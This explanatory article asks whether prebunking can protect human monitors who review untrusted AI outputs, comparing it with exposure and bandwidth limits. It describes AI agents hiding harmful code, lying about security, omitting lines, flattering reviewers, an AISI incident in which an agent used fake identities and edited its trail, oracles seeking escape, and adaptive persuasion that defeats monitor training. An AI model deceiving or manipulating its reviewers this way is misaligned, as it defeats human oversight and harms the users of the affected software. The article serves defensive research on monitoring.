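# Can prebunking protect human monitors who read the outputs of untrusted AI systems?

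## Human monitors and the two ways to protect them

Organisations that use AI systems often have human monitors, people who read the systems' outputs in order to approve, reject, rate or report them. For example, an engineer reads a coding agent's proposed change before it goes into a product. A paid rater scores a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the next model on the scores. A security analyst goes through automated alerts and decides which to pass on. A system is untrusted when nobody has established its aims and it may be working against the monitor. Monitoring an untrusted system is harder because the monitor has to judge the work partly from text that the system wrote.

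There are two broad ways to protect a human monitor from persuasion. One is to limit what the monitor reads. The other is prebunking, also known as inoculation, which teaches people to recognise persuasive tricks before they encounter them. Psychologists developed it for people facing propaganda and misinformation, and whether it helps people who monitor AI outputs is an open question.

### What a monitor does

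Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to make its login page faster. The agent submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits to the shared code, along with a short report. It writes that it moved some lookups into a cache, that all tests pass and that nothing about security has changed. Six of the 900 lines in the pull request skip a permission check for certain accounts. A reviewer has twenty minutes to approve the change or send it back.

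A monitor can read every line of code an agent writes, and some people do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, one of whom insisted on reading and approving every line. Others took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. The agent wrote the plan and the summary, and often the tests too. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

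Such text can be wrong without ill intent. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) documents descriptions in which agents understate the scope of a change or claim edits they never made. It reports a severe mismatch in 1.7% of cases.

A similar case to the login one, apparently intentional, occurred in July 2026 during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent working on a cybersecurity exercise tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had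 left internet access open and switched off the developer's cybersecurity filters, so the episode is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to shape what someone believes or does. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction that suits the monitor's problem well, between rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits the reader's biases and mental shortcuts. Deception is manipulation that aims to plant a false belief.

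One pull request can contain rational persuasion, manipulation and deception. The agent persuades rationally if it reports that login time fell by half and attaches the measurements. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives a clear example of manipulation, in which a message tells its reader that they have always had brilliant instincts and then moves straight to approval without any argument about the work. The agent deceives if it writes that permissions are untouched. It also deceives if it describes the cache accurately but leaves out the six lines, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) calls implicit deception.

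(Dassanayake and colleagues use "manipulation" more widely, to take in bribes, threats and even rational argument when a system uses it against its overseers' interests. They have a reason for including the last one. Clear and well-structured reasoning is what everyone wants from an AI system, so there is very little to catch when a system argues well for a bad decision.)

A system can come to seek approval in two ways. Training can teach it to do so without any plan on its part. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that when people cannot evaluate outputs reliably, their feedback risks rewarding outputs that merely look good, including flattery and misleading information. Alternatively, the system may need approval to achieve another goal, as it needed the maintainer's approval in the AISI test.

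The most effective technique depends on the work under review. When a change is good, a system can easily make a sound argument that survives checking. When the change is bad, it can still argue from true points by picking the ones that favour approval. Flattery and urgency don't depend on the code, so the system can use the same sentence with any change. A lie is most useful when the truth would get the change rejected, but a monitor who opens the right file will see that it is false. An omission is safer for the system because it leaves no sentence to check. These differences matter when choosing a defence. For example, software that strips flattery from the agent's report would leave in the false statement about permissions.

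### Changing the text or preparing the reader

An exposure limit is any measure that reduces or changes what the monitor reads. Jain and colleagues tried several with raters who were checking whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were true. The raters used an AI assistant that could split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason to a verdict and attach a confidence score. Some raters saw the verdict and the confidence score, while others saw only search results and quotations and had to reach their own verdict. That assistant was meant to help, but the same idea applies to the login change. The reviewer gets the edits, a list of the files they touch and test results from the company's own servers, but none of the agent's prose. In a milder version, a second AI system summarises the report or rewrites it in neutral language. A bandwidth limit instead caps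 how much the agent can say, perhaps to forty words or the answers to three fixed yes-or-no questions, on the theory that a short message leaves little room for persuasion.

Prebunking prepares the reader and leaves the text unchanged. By analogy with a vaccine, it warns people of a persuasion attempt and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which researchers used 90-second videos in YouTube's advertising slot to show about 5.4 million users mild examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. A session for code reviewers might use an invented report that praises the reader's eye for clean code and mentions that the whole release is waiting. The trainer would then point out that the report could include the same praise and time pressure if the code were broken,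 and open the file that the report left out. A later repetition or reminder is called a booster. Telling reviewers that the agent may try to persuade them, without a worked example, is called an advance warning, which is cheaper but gives them less information.

Removing the agent's prose also removes some of the context that reviewers use. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) notes that reviewers understand a change partly through its description, and practitioners already complain of missing context about why a change was made. Prebunking leaves the prose in place, but it relies on the reviewer remembering the lesson and recognising the trick in an unfamiliar form, even when tired.

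Live warnings are neither fully prebunking nor fully a limit on exposure. In Wachowiak and colleagues' set-up, a second AI model, the "warden", follows the conversation and after each message either sends the user a private note or stays silent. It cannot block anything. For the login change, the reviewer might see a note beside the report: "The agent states that security is unaffected but gives no evidence, so check the permission files." She still reads everything the agent wrote, so the warning is at most a weak exposure limit. Unlike prebunking, it teaches her nothing in advance; it arrives with the message and concerns that message. She also depends on a second system, which can raise false alarms about honest work.

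### The two errors and how to count them

A reviewer can err by approving a bad change or by rejecting a good one. A defence can easily prevent the first error by causing more of the second. A reviewer who rejects everything after a training session will let no sabotage through, but she will have learned nothing about telling good changes from bad ones.

So two quantities need separating. Discernment is the ability to tell misleading outputs from sound ones. Response bias is a general tendency to distrust or to accept, whatever the quality of the output. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions of this sort, measures discernment with a score known as d-prime (d′). The underlying picture is that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Misleading outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the monitor flags whatever lies above her personal threshold.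 D-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of misleading outputs she flags) − z(share of sound outputs she flags)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that both ranges are bell-shaped and equally wide. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart flags both equally often, so they score zero.

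A monitor who flags 60% of misleading outputs and 20% of sound ones has a score of 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. If she flags 70% of misleading outputs after some intervention, whether she has improved depends on the share of sound outputs she now flags. The last two columns of the table apply her rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are misleading.

| | Flags misleading | Flags sound | d′ | Misleading outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
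|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 6 of 10 | 198 of 990 |
| More distrust | 70% | 29% | 1.1 | 7 of 10 | 287 of 990 |
| More discernment | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 7 of 10 | 198 of 990 |

In the middle row she has only lowered her threshold, so she catches one more misleading output but also raises 89 more false alarms. That may be a good trade if the misleading output would have handed over customer accounts. But her employer could probably have achieved much the same result without training, by telling her to be stricter, so a defence has to raise d-prime to be worth using.

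In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) recorded how often people followed a chatbot's advice at the points where it was steering them. That rate could fall because people became more discerning or because they simply trusted the chatbot less. Wachowiak and colleagues also gave each participant two conversations with a harmless assistant, so they could count both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Prebunking researchers also worry that their technique could make people more distrustful in general, as the title of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) suggests.

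Trials report their results in many units, so the usual way to compare them is the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If trained monitors average a d-prime of 1.4 and untrained ones 1.1, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, then d is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average trained monitor does better than about 69% of untrained ones. The effect size d is different from d-prime, which measures how well a person separates two kinds of output. Because d can compare groups on any scale, a large d can reflect response bias alone if the scale is "how suspicious are you of this message?"

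### What nobody has tested

No published trial appears to have tested whether prebunking helps professional monitors check the work of an adversarial model. Dassanayake and colleagues proposed training employees against AI manipulation in 2025 but acknowledged that their proposed defences were unproven. More than a year later, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, still listed training people in common persuasion tactics as future work. They also asked eight researchers to estimate how much a scheming AI system's persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision in several scenarios. For the scenario in which an engineer merges a vulnerable change, the estimates ranged from under 5 percentage points to over 30.

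Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the trial nearest to this question, comparing briefings before the conversation with live warnings during it. Their 150 participants were members of the public who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation, and the researchers scripted where each manipulation would occur. *Coding With "Enemy"* is closer to the reviewer's situation. In that study, over 100 people worked with coding agents that were sabotaging them, and 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

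The gap has practical causes. Employees of the leading AI companies are hard to recruit, as Levy and colleagues point out, and the trust that builds over months of working with a system is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. Participants who know they are in a study of manipulation also become harder to manipulate, according to research that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, and ethics boards limit how much an experimenter can hide.

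The answer therefore has to come from related evidence: prebunking trials with members of the public, trials with AI persuaders, experiments on people checking AI outputs, and studies of training in other workplaces. None of the people studied quite match the reviewer. She knows the code and can open the file to check a claim, while most participants in a misinformation trial have no similar way to check a headline. She also reads agents' reports every working day, against deadlines, long after any briefing. And she may face an adaptive persuader, which few trials include. Such a system changes its approach in response to the defence it meets. For example, if reviewers learn to distrust compliments, it can stop complimenting them and leave out the six lines instead.

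## What theory predicts for each defence

Psychologists have two accounts of what prebunking changes in a reviewer, and they lead to different predictions about whether a trained reviewer could cope with an agent that switches from flattery to leaving things out. The theory of exposure limits comes mostly from people asking how anyone could safely read the answers of an AI system far smarter than themselves.

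### Practice against a weakened attack

William McGuire, the psychologist who founded inoculation theory, worked with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people rarely hear anyone attack these beliefs, they are very sure of them but very bad at defending them, much as someone raised in a germ-free room has little resistance to viruses.

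On McGuire's account, inoculation takes two steps. First the person has to feel that her belief is open to attack, which psychologists call threat, and this motivates her to prepare a defence. Then she sees a weak version of the attack along with a refutation she can use in that defence. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (2025) describes the refutation as a chance to practise, and reports that threat and refutation together protect people better than threat alone. An advance warning supplies only the threat, so it should protect people less than full prebunking. Trainers also have little to gain from frightening people as much as possible. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026), people may need a certain amount of threat to start defending themselves, but more than that doesn't necessarily increase their resistance.

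McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the refutation step on 168 students at the University of Illinois. The students believed they were helping to develop a test of analytical ability, and underlined the key clause in each paragraph of several 600-word passages about health. One passage raised and refuted two objections to yearly medical check-ups: that they would swamp medical facilities and that they would interfere with specialisation among doctors. A later passage attacked yearly check-ups. It either used the same two objections at full strength or brought in new ones, for example that check-ups make people hypochondriacs. The students then rated their own belief on a 15-point scale. These are the averages over four such beliefs:

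| What the students read | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Refutation, then an attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then an attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments, then an attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

Refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against the others. This looks bad for monitors, because an adaptive persuader would simply use the others. But McGuire suspected that his students had run out of time. He had fitted the whole experiment into a two-hour session, and two earlier experiments, with gaps of two days and a week between defence and attack, had found good protection against new arguments too. He reasoned that threat sends people off to look for arguments of their own, which takes a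 while if they have never needed any. Later the motive wears off. Protection against new arguments should then rise for a time after training before it falls. (Other psychologists put the fall down to forgetting.)

Students who read only supporting arguments were the most confident group before the attack, at 13.48. The attack then lowered their score by 2.94 points, compared with 2.50 for students with no defence, and they ended up only slightly above those students. So reviewers' feeling well prepared after a training session is poor evidence that they are. Supporting arguments did help alongside a refutation, probably because they gave students ready material to use. A course for code reviewers would therefore explain why the permission checks exist as well as rebut excuses for skipping them.

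*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, leaving two to seven days between defence and attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated ones and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. So the basic effect replicated, although on antibiotics, one of the two topics, inoculated students did not do reliably better than untreated ones.

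Inoculation in McGuire's sense protects beliefs that people already hold. A reviewer who opens a new pull request doesn't yet believe anything about it, but she does have working rules, for instance that a second person must look at any change to permissions. Such rules are quite like truisms, because everyone in the office agrees with them and hardly anyone has had to defend them against a fluent argument for an exception. Classic inoculation therefore seems well suited to protecting them. A trainer could present the argument "this change is too small to need a second reviewer", show what is wrong with it, and expect the lesson to hold when an agent makes the same argument more persuasively.

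McGuire expected different results for beliefs that people already know to be controversial. His attacks were printed passages that the students had to read, and he thought it risky to assume that the defences would also work against friends or an authority figure in the room. An AI agent that answers objections and remembers what the reviewer said last week is even less like a printed passage.

### From arguments to techniques

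van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, distinguish issue-based from technique-based inoculation. The issue-based kind refutes a particular claim, as McGuire did. The technique-based kind teaches people to spot methods that turn up behind many claims, such as emotional manipulation or faulty logic. Monitors need a good deal of the second, because nobody can refute in advance what an agent will write about code that doesn't exist yet.

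Either kind can be passive or active. In passive inoculation the trainer supplies the counterargument, and in active inoculation people produce their own, often in a game or quiz. In a passive session, reviewers might read a misleading agent report with notes in the margin. In an active one, they might write such a report themselves and try to get a colleague to approve a bad change. If practice protects people, active training should work better, but van der Linden and colleagues found few direct comparisons. Fransen and colleagues note that the reading and writing versions in McGuire's first experiment produced the same results.

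A more serious problem, according to Fransen and colleagues, is that McGuire's theory doesn't really cover technique-based training. His treatment strengthens a belief people already hold by getting them to think up reasons for it. Technique-based training leaves the belief as it was and tries to get people to recognise a trick, but a person can recognise a trick and still fall for it. If Fransen and colleagues are right, the classic experiments, including their own successful replication, provide little evidence about the kind of prebunking that monitors would mostly get.

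A theory from consumer research fits better. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how they draw on this knowledge when somebody tries to persuade them. The important idea for prebunking is that learning about a tactic changes what it means to the person it is used on. A customer who is flattered by a shop assistant's compliment may, once she thinks of compliments as a sales tactic, learn something about the assistant from the same words. Consumer researchers have found this with survey questions too. Asking people whether they intend to do something can change what they later do, and the effect weakens when people learn about it.

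Knowing about a tactic helps a monitor only if she thinks of it while reading. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a section of an online textbook, summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people are more likely to suspect a persuasion motive when the idea comes to mind easily and they have mental capacity to spare. The reviewer has twenty minutes to read 900 lines, and working out what the code does takes up most of her attention, so she may not think of flattery even if she knows all about it.

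### What a trained monitor should catch

Prebunking should therefore work best against techniques that people can name and expect. Flattery and false urgency are good candidates because they are visible in the text and most people have met them before. False statements are harder to recognise because a claim like "Permissions are untouched" looks the same whether or not it is true. Training can at most get the reviewer to open the permission files whenever she reads that claim. An omission leaves nothing in the text to recognise. A sound argument built from carefully chosen facts is also hard to detect unless the reviewer asks which facts are missing.

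(A trainer can teach reviewers to ask that, of course, and to open certain files every time. But then the protection comes from a checking routine, and a checklist might do just as well as a course on persuasion.)

Recognising a technique must also help the monitor judge the output. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Tom Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. Flattery is highly symmetric. Step-by-step deduction is asymmetric, at least in principle, because a reader who follows the steps has a chance of finding the false one.

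Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 reports are misleading, and that flattery appears in 30% of the misleading reports and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 3 misleading reports and 99 sound ones with flattery, so a reviewer who spots it should raise her estimate of the probability that the report is misleading from 1% to about 3%. This is useful information, but it hardly justifies rejecting the change. If flattery is just as common in sound reports as in misleading ones, spotting it should not change her estimate, and acting on it shifts her response bias without improving her discernment.

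Prebunking can backfire when a misleading AI system adapts to it. For example, if monitors learn to distrust flattery and the misleading system stops using it, the only flattery left comes from harmless systems that flatter routinely, so the training makes monitors distrust honest reports. Trainers would have to keep checking which techniques still accompany misleading reports and update the course when those techniques change.

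### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, don't rely on the reader's judgement. They define an oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead its users to release it. Their argument doesn't depend on real systems being like this, because a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe under milder ones.

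A low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a fixed list, L, from which its designers have excluded anything dangerous. If the list is too long to inspect, they estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only messages shorter than K. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could manipulate anyone.

The oracle still needs a reason to answer well. Suppose that L is a list of companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. After the week is over, the oracle earns

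R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward depends on what the shares did, so the oracle gains nothing by sounding convincing. (It could gain by making its answer come true, since investors may buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best.)

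The design also needs the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cares about later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the problem with a small example. Suppose that designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 messages, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but the reader sees one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and nobody has grounds for thinking that all of them are safe. If one combination would get both oracles released, each has a reason to send its half. The designers can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can't check the first half without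 the second, they shouldn't split the question.

A reviewer who lets an agent answer three yes-no questions about each change gets only one of eight possible messages each time, but over forty changes she receives 120 bits. The system can use them to deceive her without a secret code, by answering truthfully thirty-nine times to earn her trust and then lying on the fortieth. It would have no motive to do this only if it cared about nothing beyond its next reward. Monitors can't assume that an untrusted system's aims are this limited, so they can't count on the single-episode condition where they most need it.

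The one-bit cap stops the agent from arguing that permissions are unaffected, but the agent can still lie by ticking the box that says so. Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by scoring answers against what happens afterwards. This is easy with share prices, but the effects of a security hole may take months to appear, or nobody may ever notice them.

Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers and removes the reward for persuasion instead. On a small random share of occasions, called erasures, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true result and scores the oracle on its accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

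R′ = I × R

where R is the accuracy score and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since the only answers that earn anything are ones that nobody reads, the oracle gains nothing by writing to influence a reader. For a numerical question, R can be −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, and the oracle then does best by giving its honest expectation of F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Public predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would make if nobody saw its predictions.

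A developer could do something similar with a coding agent by sending a random share of its changes to an automatic test system, letting no reviewer see the accompanying reports, and training the agent on those results alone. Training would then never reward the agent for winning reviewers' approval through persuasive writing. This addresses a system that has learned to seek approval because training rewarded it, but does much less about one that needs approval for some goal it already has. It also moves the difficulty to building an automatic scorer that the agent cannot fool.

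### How short is a safe message?

The low-bandwidth design needs a value for K, and Armstrong and O'Rourke don't offer one. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has offered a guess, as part of an idea called security amplification. Christiano asks whether a group of people could be harder to manipulate than any one of its members. An attack here is a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument that she should sabotage the work. Adding more readers doesn't help if they all see the same argument, since it may well work on all of them. In security amplification, the group splits a large question into small ones and gives each person only a small one, so nobody reads the whole question.

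The argument needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano suggests −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person would come up with question Q if asked to pick one at random. Common questions are simple on this measure and odd ones are complex. Let k₀ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further, and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The group is safe if

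k_A > k₀

because it can then split anything as complex as an attack into parts that are all simpler than any attack. Someone who wants to manipulate the group needs a more complex message than would work on one person. Groups made up of groups should be harder still to attack.

Splitting a question makes it simpler when the same part could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16 parts, each part has to lose about 5 bits of information about where it came from. It would be hard to preserve an elaborate argument for sabotage through that loss.

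The whole scheme then depends on simple messages being safe. Christiano feels fairly confident that a set of 10⁸ (100 million) possible inputs would contain no attack, feels unsafe about numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between attacks would begin. No team could test anything close to 10³⁰ inputs, but ten people might be able to roughly test the lower figure in a year. A person who tries one message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through more than 200,000 in a year, so ten people manage about 2 million. Christiano expects them to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they look for promising ones instead of sampling at random. Their year of searching would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random tries, a range that includes 100 million. With random sampling alone, they would need about fifty years to try that many.

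The imagined reader is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues have briefed on every problem they can think of. If the search found an attack, Christiano suspects the team could strengthen the reader against it. So this argument for an exposure limit already assumes something very like prebunking. It includes no figure for a reader who hasn't been briefed.

A monitor's employer would probably set a limit in words, so the figures need converting. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages.

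| | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, or yes-no answers | 27 | 100 |
| Words from a fixed list of 10,000 | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Words of ordinary English | about 5 | about 18 |

The last row is calculated at about one bit per character, and it is higher because English is predictable. The researcher William Saunders has published other conversions of the same range. Saunders gives 2 to 7 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, which agrees with the table, but also 10 to 38 words of typical English, which seems to be a slip. That would put only 2.6 bits in a word, which is about a classic estimate for a single letter. The figures make sense as 10 to 38 letters, or about two to eight words.

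By this standard, limits that sound strict are very loose. A forty-word summary carries about 220 bits, more than twice the amount that already worries Christiano. Three yes-no answers carry 3 bits. The reviewer also has to read the agent's code, where comments and variable names can carry a message as well as a report can. At thirty characters a line and one bit per character, 900 lines carry 27,000 bits. To meet the kind of bandwidth limit in the theory, the reviewer would have to stop reading the agent's work.

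These numbers deserve only modest weight because they rest on one person's intuition about an imaginary reader and are counts of possible messages, with no measure of their effects. Christiano is also worried about a message that turns the reader against her colleagues, which is more dramatic than what most monitors face. The reviewer can let the login change through just because she believes four words, "all permission tests passed". A bandwidth limit therefore protects her much better from being persuaded to change her mind than from being misinformed.

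### What a low-bandwidth reader loses

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work tend to confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the material as she can and hands parts of it to others. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a limited set, although she can pass other material along unread. In principle, a table listing her response to every input in the set could replace her.

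The objection follows from that table. People know a great deal that they can't put into words, and they often use this knowledge only when they see a whole problem. A translator who sees only a fragment of a French sentence will translate it badly. If the task is split into small enough pieces, the group can't use its members' French at all and can only advise looking the words up in a dictionary. Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth system would learn explicit rules for reasoning, which people would have to work out first, and wouldn't really learn to reason from humans.

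Code review relies on this sort of knowledge. Suppose the six lines in the login change skip the permission check for accounts marked "legacy", and a line in a different file lets users mark their own accounts. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself. An experienced reviewer who sees both may feel uneasy before she can say why, but she would have no reason to if she were given one file at a time.

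Christiano accepts that the group would lose some abilities but thinks it could recover many of them by other routes. One example is a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the ears with a claim about two lines and an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and believes that an honest debater can win quite easily. This is encouraging for questions that a judge can settle by checking a fact. It is less clear that a reviewer's unease can be settled this way, and someone still has to think to ask about the legacy accounts.

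For ordinary monitoring, the sensible compromise is to limit the agent's prose and leave its code intact. The reviewer still sees the entire problem, but less of the prose, which is the easiest part to fill with persuasion. This gives up the guarantee, because 27,000 bits of the agent's work still reach her, but it may help anyway. Experimenters have begun to test such summaries and filters on people who check AI outputs.

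### Using both defences

One combined proposal, circulated on AI safety forums, has a weaker model rephrase everything a stronger one writes before a person reads it. If the stronger model's influence lies in its exact wording, rephrasing should disrupt it. The weaker model can also rephrase the person's replies, so that the stronger model learns less about them. The proposal bans training the stronger model on users' reactions to the rephrased text, since it could otherwise learn to write things that still persuade people after rephrasing. However, a good paraphrase preserves false statements and omissions.

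The same proposal includes limits on contact with the model. People might receive no more than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour, or the model might be allowed to produce only mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. The main recommendation is to have a few specialists do all the early talking to a new model, working in pairs whose members have very different backgrounds. They would have no power over the company's code or computers, so a specialist whom the model persuaded could do little to help it. This would suit code review well, because persuading a reviewer is much less useful if the reviewer can't merge a change without an independent security check.

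These measures assume that neither people nor software can easily detect the manipulation. If that is true, training people to recognise techniques won't achieve much, and limiting contact and power makes more sense. If people can learn to detect most of the manipulation, training is cheaper and lets the reviewer keep all her information. Much of the choice between the two defences therefore depends on how detectable the manipulation is, which may well change as models improve.

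Davidson proposes finding out which techniques people can learn to detect, and keeping the training up to date. In a secure setting, a developer would train a "persuader" model to convince people of statements that the developer already knows to be true or false. A second model would analyse the conversations and describe the techniques in terms that people can follow. Staff would then learn about the worst techniques, and the developer would test whether the lessons made them less vulnerable. A third model, the detector, would learn to flag the same techniques during real work, while people checked a random sample of its flags. The persuader would then be trained against people who have the detector's help, which would push it towards new techniques, and the cycle would repeat until no more emerged. The developer would repeat the whole process for each new generation of models and would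 never release the persuader.

This is the closest thing in the theory to a prebunking course that can keep up with an adaptive persuader. Davidson would like the statements to resemble those in the monitors' real work, such as explanations of why an agent wrote code in a certain way. He would also prefer to test the monitors during their normal duties, without telling them that deception is more likely than usual. The deployed system would then have to invent a deception that the persuader missed while trying as hard as it could.

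Davidson also describes a check that doesn't depend on anyone's ability to resist persuasion. Suppose an agent says it wrote some code in an odd way to make it run faster, but the reviewer suspects it was trying to open a security hole. The developer can restore a copy of the agent to its state just before it wrote the code and give it the same task in a slightly different codebase, where the odd code would no longer open a hole. If the copy writes the code in the normal way, speed was probably not the reason. The developer can also give a second copy a codebase where the odd code would still open the hole but wouldn't run any faster. If that copy writes the odd code anyway, the original agent's explanation was probably false.

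Davidson doubts that the training cycle would work for systems far more intelligent than people, who may use techniques that nobody can understand even after an explanation. The cycle would also be slow, because it needs experiments with human participants. It would produce a tested collection of ways to manipulate people, which could do a lot of harm if it leaked before the defences were ready. Leaks would be hard to prevent, because it is hard to train thousands of monitors to resist techniques without describing the techniques to them. The training would also miss some manipulation entirely. Davidson's example is an AI that never says anything bad about a group it wants to undermine but avoids saying anything good. A monitor reading one output at a time could not detect this, so Davidson suggests measuring the average tone of what the system writes about different groups.

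## How much prebunking helps in controlled trials

In most trials of prebunking, members of the public take a short lesson and then judge headlines or social media posts, some of which are misleading. On average, the lesson produces a small to medium drop in how much people believe the misleading ones. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because people get better at telling misleading posts from sound ones or because they just become more suspicious of both.

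### What participants do

The simplest form of prebunking is an article. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Some learned why two election rumours were false, either from articles or from a chatbot with the same content. The others got similar material on an unrelated subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short news articles that spread the rumours. In one, an audit in New Mexico had supposedly found thousands of dead people and voters over 120 years old on the electoral roll. Participants rated their agreement with each rumour from 0 to 10.

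Games require more participation. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes the best-known one, *Bad News*, in which the player produces fake news and tries to attract followers without losing all credibility. It takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Participants rate the reliability of the same posts from 1 to 7 before and after playing. One of the false posts alleged that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the price of bitcoin. A control group usually plays Tetris instead. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, takes five minutes and deals with COVID-19.

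In a video trial, participants watch either a short film about one manipulation technique or a film on an unrelated subject. They then rate how manipulative or trustworthy invented posts are. Each post has a manipulative and a neutral version. In a test on emotional language, the neutral version might report that a company has recalled a baby food, while the manipulative version might call the food a horrifying threat to helpless infants. One set of six such trials had about 6,500 participants. Their films used humorous, made-up examples so that nobody would feel a need to defend their political side.

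Researchers sometimes call an item misleading even when it is true. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, look for signs of manipulation. They cite a *Chicago Tribune* headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine", which was accurate but implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, when there was no evidence of that at the time. Recognising falsehood and recognising manipulation are therefore different skills, and Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed them separately in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*. A code reviewer needs both skills, because an agent can mislead her with a report in which every sentence is true.

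### The average effect

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with a total of 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by d = 0.36, which means that about 64% of untreated people believed it more than the average inoculated person did. Inoculation also raised belief in true information by d = 0.20, and it improved discernment by d = 0.20 in the 12 studies that measured it.

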